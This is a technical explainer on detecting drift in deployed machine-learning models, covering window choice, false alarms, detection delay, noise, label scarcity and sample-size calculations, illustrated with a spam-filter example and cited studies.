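# Detecting changes in deployed model behaviour with sliding windows: detection speed, false alarms and noise

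## What a change detector does and how it can go wrong

A change detector is a procedure that follows a series of measurements and raises an alarm when the process behind them seems to have changed. People who run machine-learning models need one because a model that worked well at release can get worse later without crashing or returning an error message. For example, a spam filter might misclassify 10% of incoming messages for months, a rate its owner accepts, and then one Tuesday start misclassifying 15%. The owner can't see this rate directly. If users or staff report the right answer for each message, the owner sees only a sequence of correct and incorrect results, and has to work out from it that the error rate changed on Tuesday.

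A simple monitor for this filter records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. These observations arrive one after another and form a stream. The monitor keeps the latest 100 in a detection window and the 100 before them in a reference window, which stands for normal behaviour. Both windows slide forward one place with every new answer. The monitor then computes a test statistic, a single number for how much the windows differ. Here, the statistic is the number of errors in the detection window minus the number in the reference window. If it reaches a threshold that the owner set beforehand, the monitor raises an alarm.

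Before Tuesday both windows hold about 10 errors, and the difference between them fluctuates around zero. A hundred messages after the change, the detection window holds about 15 errors and the reference window still holds about 10. After another hundred, the reference window also contains only messages from after the change, and the difference returns to around zero, so this monitor can detect the change only for a limited time. In the more usual arrangement, described in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), the reference window stays fixed and only the detection window moves. Most of the difficulty comes from chance variation in the error counts. An unchanged filter makes 15 or more errors in roughly 7% of batches of 100 messages, and a filter whose error rate has risen to 15% makes 10 or fewer in roughly one batch in ten.

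*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces change detection to industrial quality control, where Walter Shewhart's control chart tested each new sample from a production line by itself. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from past samples as well. Researchers on data streams took up the problem in the 1990s. Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs how a business process runs from its logged events, took it up from about 2011.

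### What counts as drift

Data in a stream always varies, so *Dealing with Change*, a chapter from the book on the MOA stream-mining software, defines a change as a shift in the data's statistical properties that is larger than chance fluctuation can explain. To make this exact, researchers treat each item as a random draw from a probability distribution. In *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write P<sub>t</sub> for the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers at time t, and say that drift occurs at t+1 if P<sub>t</sub> ≠ P<sub>t+1</sub>. Researchers call this concept drift, where the "concept" is the joint distribution.

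The monitor cannot observe P<sub>t</sub> directly and gets only one draw from it at each time step, so it has to pool draws in windows. Taken literally, the definition of drift also includes changes that are too small to matter or that last for a single step. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) addresses this by adding quantities to the definition. It defines the magnitude of a drift as the distance between the distributions before and after, and it counts a distribution as stable only if it holds for some minimum time. The paper leaves that minimum open because it differs between fields. For monitoring, drift is best read as a lasting change.

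The spam filter's error rate can rise from 10% to 15% for several quite different reasons. Suppose the filter misclassifies 5% of English messages and 25% of all others, and three quarters of the mail is English, which gives an error rate of 10%. If the company opens an office abroad and the English share falls to half, the error rate rises to 15%. Only the inputs have changed, and the filter treats each message exactly as it did before. Or suppose one message in twenty is a newsletter that readers used to want and now regard as spam. The filter still lets it through, which is now an error. In this case the mail is the same, but the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. A change in the inputs, P(X), is usually called virtual drift or covariate shift, and a change in the relation, P(y|X), is usually called real drift. These terms are not used consistently. Gama and colleagues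 list several published meanings of "virtual drift", some of which conflict, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) matches the pair to another pair of terms, exogenous and endogenous drift.

A third possibility is that the model or the software around it has changed. The definitions above don't cover this, because a joint distribution of inputs and correct answers doesn't include the model. The owner, or the company that hosts the filter, may have installed a new version of the model, or changed the software so that long messages now lose their last paragraphs. The outputs then differ even though the mail and what readers want are the same. Work on data streams rarely considers this case because it mostly assumes that whoever monitors the model also controls it, but someone who rents a model from another company can't assume that.

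These cases look identical in the stream of correct and incorrect predictions, so an alarm on the error rate is evidence that something changed but doesn't show what. A large change can also be nearly invisible in the overall error rate. Webb and colleagues describe drift that affects only part of the input space, such as a new form of fraud that appears while all the older forms continue unchanged. If the spam filter starts to fail on every message in a language that makes up 1% of the mail, the overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point.

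### How a change unfolds

Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. In a sudden drift, often called "abrupt", the new distribution replaces the old one at a single moment. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that swaps a sensor for one calibrated differently. In a gradual drift, observations come from both distributions for a while, but more and more often from the new one. Gama and colleagues illustrate this with a reader who moves from one kind of property news to another but keeps going back to the old kind for some time. An incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In a recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back.

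A company that sends 5% of its traffic to a new model version on Monday, 20% on Wednesday and all of it by the weekend produces gradual drift. A spam filter that falls a little further behind spammers' tricks each day produces incremental drift. A detector cannot distinguish the two from the error stream alone. Suppose 40% of messages go at random to a version that errs 15% of the time, and the rest go to one that errs 10% of the time. Each message then has a 12% chance of a wrong answer, and a single model whose error rate has risen to 12% produces statistically the same sequence of errors. Distinguishing them requires a richer measurement, such as the wording of the answers.

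Definitions of these patterns vary. MOA treats gradual and incremental change as one type. Webb and colleagues use "gradual" for any progression in small steps and call the mixture of two behaviours "probabilistic drift". The definitions above follow most surveys, including recent ones such as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026).

Sources disagree about whether recurring changes count as drift. Webb and colleagues count the seasons as cyclical, largely predictable drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as an unforeseeable change, and on that definition hotter summers and colder winters are part of the concept. The second view seems more useful for monitoring, at least when the cycle is known. If the spam filter does worse every weekend because the mail is different, an owner who gets an alarm each Saturday will soon stop reading the alarms. But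 a detector that compares Saturday with the previous Thursday can't distinguish this weekly pattern from other changes unless someone builds the cycle into it.

### False alarms, missed changes and delay

A detector can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm), missing a change, or detecting a change late. The detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change and its alarm.

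Many detectors will cross their threshold if they run for long enough, so a change can be called missed only if someone has set a deadline. The same detector on the same data can therefore count as slow under one deadline and as having missed the change under a shorter one. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit maximum delay, counted from the moment the drift is complete, and scores the drift as missed if no alarm has come by then. An alarm that comes later still counts as false.

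MOA lists three measures of these failures: the mean time between false alarms, the missed detection rate and the mean time to detection. The last two depend on the size of the change. A detector that catches a jump from 10% to 50% within a few dozen messages may need many hundreds to catch a rise from 10% to 15%, so a claim that a detector is fast means little unless it gives the size of the change.

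Reducing one kind of failure tends to make another worse. If the spam monitor raises an alarm when the detection window holds at least 5 more errors than the reference window, an unchanged filter triggers it in about one comparison in seven. A changed filter triggers it in a little over half of comparisons once the change is complete and fills the detection window. Raising the threshold to 10 cuts false alarms to about one comparison in eighty, but the monitor then detects the changed filter in only about one comparison in six. The higher threshold also delays alarms, because more of the new behaviour has to collect in the window first. Even then, false alarms will occur before long, because the monitor makes a new comparison after every message, so the owner should decide how many are acceptable before choosing the threshold.

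Longer windows reduce both false alarms and misses, because random variation evens out over more messages, but they delay detection because the new behaviour takes longer to fill the window. Cerqueira and colleagues state the general rule that a detector that sees more data should be more accurate but will raise its alarm later, and they add that the right balance depends on the application. The theory of quickest detection deals with this trade-off by first setting a limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* defines the problem as finding the procedure with the shortest average delay within that limit. The limit is necessary because a detector that raised an alarm all the time would have no delay.

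The trade-off holds for a given test statistic on given data, but a better statistic can improve both detection speed and the false alarm rate. Page's cumulative sum is one such statistic. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the Shewhart chart loses information by ignoring past observations, while Page's method uses them and performs much better, especially when the change is small. A move from 10% to 15% is small in this sense, because no single message and hardly any single batch of 100 would reveal it. More frequent measurement also helps, if the owner can pay for it, because the same number of observations takes fewer hours to collect.

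False alarms do more harm when an alarm sets off an automatic response such as retraining. Lu and colleagues ran a standard detector on a stream of real airline data. The detector raised 36 alarms, the model adapted after each one, and its mean accuracy was 48.64%. When the same detector used a threshold that adjusted itself, it raised three alarms and accuracy rose to 58.31%. Nobody knows when the airline data changed, or therefore how many of the 36 alarms were false, but most of the adaptations evidently did no good. Lu and colleagues also prove that even perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, need not give the best accuracy, because a model that adapts to a very slight drift may lose useful knowledge. Their proof concerns how to respond to an alarm, though, and an owner who wants to know whether the model still behaves as it did last month has reason to care about a slight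 drift even if the best response is to leave the model alone.

### Noise, and why it takes time to rule out

Noise is variation in the observations that is not a lasting change. It includes the runs of good and bad luck in the spam example and wrong labels, as when a user reports a good message as spam by mistake. It also includes outliers, such as one garbled message that no filter could sort, and rare events, such as a burst of errors on the day a mail server breaks down. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines drift to exclude one-off random deviations, and Gama and colleagues say that a model need not adapt to them.

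Noise can also be permanent. MOA distinguishes persistent noise from passing outliers, which affect a monitor differently. If users always mislabel the same share of messages, the mistakes are part of the stable distribution, so they make a change harder to see but don't look like one. A shift in the amount of noise, however, does look like a change. Suppose the labels were perfect until a new contractor started getting one in sixteen wrong at random. The filter is unchanged and as accurate as before, but its measured error rate goes from 10% to 15% and stays there, so the stream has drifted by any definition.

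The size of a change does not show whether it is noise or drift. On the day of the server failure, the filter may get 60% of messages wrong, far more than the 15% that should worry its owner, but the trouble is over by the next morning. A small, permanent change is hard to notice at first. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that when a gradual drift begins, the first few observations from the new source can easily be mistaken for random noise. Outside knowledge, such as a maintenance log that records the failure, sometimes shows which it is. Within the stream itself, the only general sign of drift is that it persists, so Khan and Sadaoui require the new distribution to remain stable for some time before it counts as drift.

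Detectors can wait before declaring a change. *Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, proposes a method that tracks a classifier's error rate against a warning level and a higher drift level. When the error rate reaches the warning level, the method starts storing examples in case it needs them to train a new model. If the rate then reaches the drift level, the method declares that drift began at the warning. If the rate falls back instead, the method treats the warning as a false alarm and changes nothing.

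How long a disturbance must last before it counts as a change is partly a matter of choice. Webb and colleagues discuss "blip drift", in which a different distribution takes over for a very short time, as in an online shop's one-day Cyber Monday sale. An outlier is a single odd observation, whereas a blip is a short run of observations that belong together. Researchers disagree about whether a blip is drift at all, and some have built systems to ignore it. However, ignoring blips also delays the detection of permanent changes that start the same way. Suppose a fault sends 200 unusual messages through the spam filter and then goes away. Those messages may look exactly like the first 200 messages of a permanent change. If a detector uses only the stream and raises no alarm during the fault, it can't raise one during the first 200 messages of that change either. The longest disturbance the owner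 wants to ignore therefore sets the minimum delay in detecting a permanent change that looks the same.

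## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

The owner of the spam filter learned for every message whether the filter had been right. Most owners can get correct answers, or labels, for only part of the traffic, or have to monitor something that needs no new labels: the inputs, the outputs, or the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions. These signals respond to different causes. The table shows how three changes, each of which would raise the filter's error rate, affect each signal.

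| Signal | More mail in foreign languages | Readers stop wanting a newsletter | New software cuts the end off long messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against true labels | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Features of the raw messages | Change | No change | No change |
| Share of messages marked as spam | Probably changes | No change | Probably changes |
| Errors on a fixed set of test messages | No change | No change | Rise, if the set has long messages |

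### Errors against true labels

The error rate changes in all three cases, and it measures what the owner cares about. Monitoring it misses any drift that doesn't affect errors, which is why Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, reject it as a general tool for monitoring the source of the data, such as a factory's sensors. For people who monitor a model, the bigger drawback is that labels come late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The full wait adds to the detection delay, so if labels take 60 days, a detector that needs only one day's worth of them still raises its alarm two months after the fault. Errors computed from incomplete figures can also look reassuringly low, so *Phorecaster365*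 (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, starts to measure performance only once the sales figures are final.

An overall error rate can stay flat while a model gets much worse at its main job. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) gives an example that works out as follows for 100 products, 20 of them defective. At first, a classifier finds 15 of the defective products and wrongly flags 15 good ones. Later, it finds only 5 and wrongly flags 5. It makes 20 errors both times, but the share of defective products it finds drops from 75% to 25%.

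Their method, Linear Four Rates, therefore tracks four rates: the shares of actual positives and actual negatives that the classifier gets right, and the shares of its positive and negative predictions that are right. For each labelled item, the method updates the two rates that the item affects by the rule R ← 0.9R + 0.1c, where c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so about 90% of the weight in each R is on the latest 22 predictions that affect it. The method raises an alarm when any R leaves the range seen in simulations of an unchanged process.

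On 100 simulated streams with the change described above, Linear Four Rates made 91 correct detections within 200 items. The older method with a warning level and a drift level, which tracks the overall error rate, made none. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Wang and Abraham chose the settings to show it at its best. On one set of newsgroup messages, Linear Four Rates made only 3 correct detections, while a method that tracks only the minority class made 21 but raised six times as many false alarms. Tracking separate rates also requires more labels. If one transaction in 50 is fraudulent, an owner has to label 50 transactions on average to get one new observation of how well the model finds fraud.

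### Getting more out of few labels

A second model can help estimate the error rate when few labels are available. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model to guess the correct answers for unlabelled items, then use the few true labels to correct for its mistakes. Suppose the spam filter's error rate on the unlabelled messages is 12% when measured against the guesses. On the labelled messages, it is 11% against the guesses and 15% against the true labels. The guesses therefore give an error rate 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 16%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the second model is, but a better model makes it less noisy.

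In their tests, each time step brought 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled items. On images that became steadily noisier, the model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The method raised its alarm at about step 760 and a monitor that used only the labelled items did so at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none during the test. With a language model that began to receive harder questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors that had labels raised their alarms at about steps 500 and 530. The choice of second model made a larger difference, with the average alarm at step 509 for a small open model and step 450 for GPT-4.1. These reductions in delay are modest. Part of the remaining delay arises because Zhang and colleagues monitored the average error since deployment, which responds slowly to recent failures after a long period of good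 performance.

Owners also have to decide which items to label. Labelling suspicious-looking items finds more errors per label, but the error rate among them is not the error rate of the whole stream. Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divides the traffic into groups, samples some items more heavily than others and reweights the results to remove the bias. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) splits the labelling budget between regions where the model has recently made large errors and regions that have gone unchecked for a while, to find drift in a small part of the input space. But in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), a study of classifiers that recognise devices from their network traffic,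 labelling randomly chosen traffic did more to keep the classifier accurate than labelling items that a drift detector had picked out.

### Inputs and outputs

Any statistic that a monitor computes from the inputs depends only on their distribution, P(X), so it can't reveal that readers have lost interest in a newsletter. The outputs of an unchanged model can't reveal this either, because the model computes them from the inputs. Solozobov illustrates this with 1.37 million loans. After he flipped the recorded outcome, repaid or defaulted, for up to 25% of the loans in a year, four label-free monitors gave exactly the same readings as before. This was guaranteed because none of them uses the outcomes, so the experiment is more a check of the software than a discovery, but it does give an idea of how large a failure can go unnoticed without labels.

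Inputs can also change a lot without doing harm. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) studies forecasting models that rescale each stretch of data before using it. If sales double but keep their pattern, the rescaling removes the difference, but a monitor on the raw inputs still detects a large shift.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmless shifts cause alarms. The study ran 15 existing label-free detectors on 14 datasets, in batches of 128 rows, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms on unchanged data. On one income dataset, the shifted data were easier and the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points, but 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm on practically every batch.

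Their own method briefly retrains the last layers of the model to stay right on a small labelled set of normal data while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict on familiar data, so the method raises an alarm if the model achieves both easily. It raised no alarms on the income data, and with the better of two models it caught at least 99% of batches on six of the seven datasets with a harmful shift. However, they tuned it using shifted data, which an owner wouldn't have in advance, and it still raised alarms on nearly every batch from two datasets that they class as harmless. They count any loss of accuracy up to about 4.8 points as harmless, which would include a spam filter whose error rate went from 10% to 14%.

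The choice of columns also affects detection and false alarms. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, injected artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. A test that compares all columns jointly, including an artificial outcome column, detected 80.4% of the drifted segments when the drift was strong, with 3.2% false alarms. A test that compares one column at a time raised an alarm on every segment, drifted or not, because columns that work like ID numbers had different values in the reference and current samples even without the injected drift. The joint test was also unreliable when the injection altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes.

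Outputs are usually the easiest signal to collect, because the system produces them anyway. For language models, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) suggests monitoring refusals, user corrections, error rates for subgroups and calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. An owner can count refusals immediately but needs labels to measure calibration and subgroup errors. A higher refusal rate may mean that the model has become stricter or that users are asking for different things. Confidence is a less reliable signal than refusals, because a model can be confident when it is wrong.

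A more elaborate output signal is disagreement between versions of a model's predictions. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a model that can generate many slightly different versions of its predictions. Their monitor, D3M, records the largest share of items on which any one version contradicts the main prediction, and raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with normal data. With 50 unlabelled items per batch and a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in tissue images, 74% in everyday photographs and 69% in heart disease records. The heart disease figure is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. D3M raised few alarms on hospital data that shifted over several years with little or no loss of performance.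 Like the other label-free methods, it can't detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same.

### A fixed set of test questions

An owner can rule out the inputs as a cause by sending the same 200 messages to the filter every day. If the answers change by more than the model's own randomness explains, the model or the software around it has changed. The owner already knows the correct answers, so doesn't have to wait for labels, and can also compare log probabilities if the provider reveals them. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) warns that a model update can silently alter behaviour that someone has validated, and recommends repeating behavioural tests across updates. Each test requires one round of queries. The method misses problems with kinds of input that the messages don't include, and it can't detect a change in what users want unless someone revises the answers.

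Owners can combine cheap and expensive signals. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) mentions the Drift2Act system, which uses evidence of drift to decide how many labels to collect. This seems a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, provided some random labelling continues when the cheap signals show no drift. Otherwise nobody would notice a change that those signals miss, as in the newsletter example.

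### What to compare it with

For any signal, the owner has to choose which older observations represent normal behaviour, and this choice matters most when behaviour changes slowly. A frozen reference never changes, a sliding reference follows directly behind the detection window, and a restarted reference starts over after each alarm.

Suppose the filter's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage point a day for 50 days, from 10% to 15%. With adjacent seven-day windows, each day in the detection window comes seven days after its counterpart in the reference window, so the two average error rates differ by 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 percentage points. The difference stays at 0.7 while both windows lie within the rise, then shrinks to zero. With a frozen reference from before the rise, the difference grows to 5 percentage points within a week of the end of the rise.

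If 100 messages arrive each day, a window holds 700, and the difference between two windows varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. A difference of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from that variation, while 5 points is nearly three standard deviations. For a steady drift, the expected difference is the daily change multiplied by the number of days between the windows. An owner who prefers a moving reference can therefore leave a gap between the windows. Comparing this week with the week four weeks earlier would give an expected difference of 2.8 points.

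If the reference window slides, the activity of an intruder who stays long enough becomes part of the baseline. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) therefore keeps flagged events out of its rolling 14-day baseline until someone has resolved them. This doesn't help against slow drift, which may never produce a single observation odd enough to flag.

A frozen reference becomes outdated. Solozobov compared the loans of each year from 2009 to 2018 with those of 2008, using a combined score from his four monitors. Even without any injected fault, the score was "critical" for every year from 2011 onwards. Borrowers and lending standards had changed, so these alarms weren't false in the strict sense, but they were no longer much use. From 2012 all four monitors were above their thresholds, and when Solozobov added artificial faults to the inputs, the combined score couldn't rise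 any further. Xie cites similar doubts about fixed baselines for AI agents that learn after deployment.

Seasonal changes cause the same problem within a year. If the reference is from October, December's greetings and shop offers may set off an alarm even though the filter handles them well. A sliding reference doesn't avoid this. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) describes systems that compare six months of a customer's activity with the previous six, and so falsely flag a quiet season as a decline. It proposes using the same calendar months of the previous year as the reference.

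Restarting the reference after an alarm is common in data-stream research. The general algorithm in Khan and Sadaoui empties its window after each alarm, and Linear Four Rates resets all its rates. This works well if an alarm leads to retraining, because the old model's behaviour is then irrelevant. But the detector has little to compare with until the new reference fills up, and each false alarm discards a good reference. In the slow drift example, an alarm at an error rate of 13% would start a new reference near 13%, leaving only 2 points of the rise to detect. If nobody repairs the filter, the detector also compares later error rates with one that the owner never accepted.

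For a model that is supposed to keep behaving as it did at release, the best default is probably a frozen reference to detect slow changes and a sliding one to show whether a known difference is still growing. The owner should replace the frozen reference only after deciding that the new behaviour is acceptable, and should keep the old ones, because five replacements that each accept one more percentage point of error add up to a rise from 10% to 15%.

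## Choosing the size of a fixed window

The 100-message windows in the spam example are far too short to reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. If the owner sets the threshold so that an unchanged filter reaches it in fewer than one comparison in a thousand, those windows detect the rise only about 3% of the time. The owner can calculate the window size needed with a standard formula for comparing two proportions.

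### How many observations each window needs

Suppose each window holds w independent observations, with a true error rate of p<sub>1</sub> in the reference window and p<sub>2</sub> in the detection window. The measured difference between the windows varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of

s = √( [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / w )

The owner puts the threshold z<sub>α</sub> standard deviations above zero, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm in one comparison. For α = 0.1%, z<sub>α</sub> is 3.09, because a normally distributed quantity lands more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean 0.1% of the time. The true difference has to lie some way above the threshold, or bad luck will often pull the measured difference below it. For a 90% chance of detection (the test's power), that extra distance is z<sub>β</sub>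 = 1.28 standard deviations. The true difference must therefore equal (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)s, and solving for w gives

w = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

For a rise from 10% to 15%, the first factor is 4.37² = 19.1, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each window needs about 1,660 observations. The threshold is 3.5 percentage points, or 59 more errors in the detection window than in the reference window. A filter takes more than 16 days to fill one such window at 100 messages a day, and about four hours at 10,000 a day.

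| Rise in error rate | Observations per window |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 143 |
| 10% to 20% | 478 |
| 10% to 15% | 1,660 |
| 10% to 12.5% | 6,100 |
| 10% to 11% | 35,900 |

Each of the first three steps down the table halves the rise and multiplies the window by 3.3 to 3.7. The rise is squared in the formula, so halving the rise would quadruple the window if the bracket didn't also shrink a little. Detecting any change, however small, would require an infinitely long window, so the choice of w has to start from the smallest change worth an alarm.

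These figures are approximate. The formula uses the same s for a changed and an unchanged filter, although an unchanged filter's errors vary slightly less. Allowing for that reduces 1,660 to about 1,460. Dependence between messages has a larger effect and means the windows have to be longer than the formula suggests. If spammers send 50 nearly identical messages and the filter gets all of them wrong, the owner has learned little more than from one of them. The figures also apply to a single comparison, and a monitor that compares windows after every message needs a higher threshold and longer windows.

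There are two ways to shorten the detection window. One is to use a much longer reference window, which is easy if the reference is frozen. When the reference error rate is known almost exactly, the p<sub>1</sub> term drops out of the bracket, and the detection window for a rise from 10% to 15% needs about 975 messages. The other is to monitor the part of the stream where the change is concentrated. Suppose a language makes up 1% of the mail, and the filter's error rate on it rises from 10% to 100%. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.9%, which takes about 44,000 messages per window to detect. An owner who tracks that language separately could raise an alarm after three errors in a row, which an unchanged filter makes in 0.1% of cases. Three messages in that language arrive in about 300 messages overall. However, the owner must have chosen to track that language beforehand, and tracking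 many languages requires many tests.

### How the window size delays the alarm

When a sudden change occurs, the detection window is still full of old observations. After k new ones have arrived, they make up k/w of the window, so the expected difference is k/w of its full size. With windows of 1,660 messages and a rise of 5 points, the expected difference is 1 point after 332 messages and 2.5 points after 830. It reaches the threshold of 3.5 points after about 1,175 messages, when a single comparison has a roughly even chance of raising an alarm. The chance reaches 90% only once the window is full of new messages, and with a sliding reference it soon falls again.

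Larger changes cross the threshold sooner, but a long window still delays detection. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, the expected difference between windows of 1,660 messages reaches their 3.5-point threshold after about 290 messages. With windows of 143, it reaches the higher threshold of 14 points after about 100. However, the shorter windows detect a rise from 10% to 15% in only about 1% of comparisons.

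### Too short and too long

A window is too short when sampling error is as large as the change the owner is looking for. It is too long when the change ends before filling enough of the window. Suppose a fault doubles the filter's error rate from 10% to 20% for 500 messages. In a window of 1,660 messages, the expected difference is at most about 3 points (500/1,660 of 10 points), which is below the threshold. Two lasting changes can also fall within one window. If the error rate rises and then falls below its old level, the two changes may cancel out. If it rises twice, the owner sees one change and is unsure when it happened.

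*A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (Yamada and Matsutani, 2023) tests three window sizes on vibration data from cooling fans, using a detector small enough for a cheap microcontroller. All three data streams come from a healthy fan until the 120th sample. In the sudden case, all later samples come from a fan with holes in a blade. In the gradual case, samples from a fan with a chipped blade are mixed with healthy ones until the 600th sample, after which all samples come from the chipped fan. In the temporary case ("reoccurring" in the paper), the chipped fan appears for 50 samples and then the healthy one returns. The table gives the detection delays in samples.

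| Window size | Sudden | Gradual | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 161 | 22 |
| 50 | 60 | 157 | 62 |
| 150 | 160 | 257 | Missed |

The window in this detector is a waiting period. A neural network gives each sample an anomaly score, and a high score starts a check. Over the next w samples, the detector updates the average position of recent data, then raises an alarm if this average has moved too far from the training data. This wait explains most of the delays in the table. In the sudden case, the delays for windows of 50 and 150 are both the window size plus 10, which suggests that a check began about 10 samples after the change. The window of 10 took 53 samples, only 7 fewer than the window of 50, so its first check probably ended without an alarm.

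In the temporary case, the results for the two shorter windows are consistent with a check that began after 12 samples. If the window of 150 began its check there too, 112 of its 150 samples came from the healthy fan, which would explain why it missed the fault. The window of 50 raised its alarm 12 samples after the healthy fan had returned, so a technician responding to it would have found nothing wrong. Missing such a fault is a failure only if the owner wants to detect it, and Yamada and Matsutani recommend a larger window for anyone who would rather ignore it. The table doesn't report false alarms, which are the main reason to avoid a window of 10.

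Window size isn't always the main cause of delay. On network traffic data whose distribution shifted partway through, the same detector needed 843, 993 and 1,263 samples to detect the shift with windows of 100, 250 and 1,000. Two other detectors, which processed the data in batches of 480, needed 296. Yamada and Matsutani attribute the first detector's delay to the change being small compared with its automatically chosen threshold, and say that setting the threshold by hand could shorten the delay.

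When behaviour changes slowly, no window size gives an accurate comparison of before and after. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) describe a measurement whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector splits those steps in the middle, the two halves have means of about 2.5 and 7.5, so the measured difference is half the real one. A split near either end represents that end well and the other badly. They conclude that an alarm is evidence about the chosen windows and not necessarily about the process that produced the data, and that drift detection is therefore "ill-posed". This seems too strong for a monitor with a frozen reference window. An owner who has accepted the behaviour in that window only needs to know whether recent behaviour differs from it, not how it changed in between. The argument does apply to anyone who infers the date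 or size of a change directly from an alarm.

### Other ways to compare the contents

The simplest comparison is to subtract one error rate from another. Four widely used detectors use a fixed window in other ways, and each method affects how long the window needs to be.

**KSWIN** compares whole distributions, so it suits continuous measurements such as a model's confidence scores. Raab, Heusinger and Schleif (2020), in *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams*, keep the latest 300 values. At each step, the detector takes the newest 30 and draws another 30 at random from the older 270. For every value x, it compares the share of each group that is at or below x. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The detector raises an alarm if this statistic exceeds √(−ln α / r), where r is the number of values in each group. With r = 30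 and α = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.55.

On a stream of correct and incorrect answers, the gap is the difference in error rates. KSWIN with these settings would therefore need at least 17 more errors in one group of 30 than in the other to raise an alarm, and would almost never detect a rise from 10% to 15%. Raab and colleagues deliberately kept r small because a large group makes the test react to tiny differences. A less drastic remedy is to decide how large a gap matters and ignore smaller ones. Because the draw is random, two runs on the same data can also give different alarms. Hinder and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by comparing two consecutive windows.

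The original test of KSWIN is hard to interpret. On about 1.2 million time steps of artificial data, a third of which contained a drift, it raised an alarm at 5.2% of the steps with a drift and 6.4% of the steps without one. Alarms may have been no more common at drifts partly because almost all the drifts came from a few streams that changed at practically every step, which left no stable period to compare with. Raab and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm in their system because it quickly retrains on recent data, but that argument doesn't apply when an owner has to investigate each alarm.

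**FHDDM** (Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method) compares the accuracy over the latest n predictions with the highest accuracy that any window has reached since the last alarm (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017, *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*). It raises an alarm when the current accuracy is at least √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) below that maximum, where δ is a small probability that limits false alarms. In the paper's worked example, n is 10 and δ is 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.28. Seven of the first ten predictions are correct, so the highest accuracy starts at 0.7. The data change after the 12th prediction, and the accuracy falls far enough for an alarm at the 18th.

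The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Because the inequality holds for any error rate, the threshold is higher than necessary when errors are rare. With δ = 10<sup>−7</sup>, the value that Pesaranghader and colleagues used, the window would need about 3,200 predictions before a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% reached the threshold. FHDDM also can't detect an improvement, which an owner might want to know about if it reveals that someone has replaced the model.

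Pesaranghader and colleagues tested FHDDM with different window sizes on an artificial stream with four drifts. The two classes swap places at each drift, so a previously accurate classifier suddenly gets most answers wrong. FHDDM detected all four drifts at every window size tested, with no false alarms.

| Window size | Fall in accuracy needed for an alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57 points | 39 |
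| 100 | 28 points | 49 |
| 200 | 20 points | 63 |
| 300 | 16 points | 66 |
| 400 | 14 points | 72 |
| 500 | 13 points | 80 |

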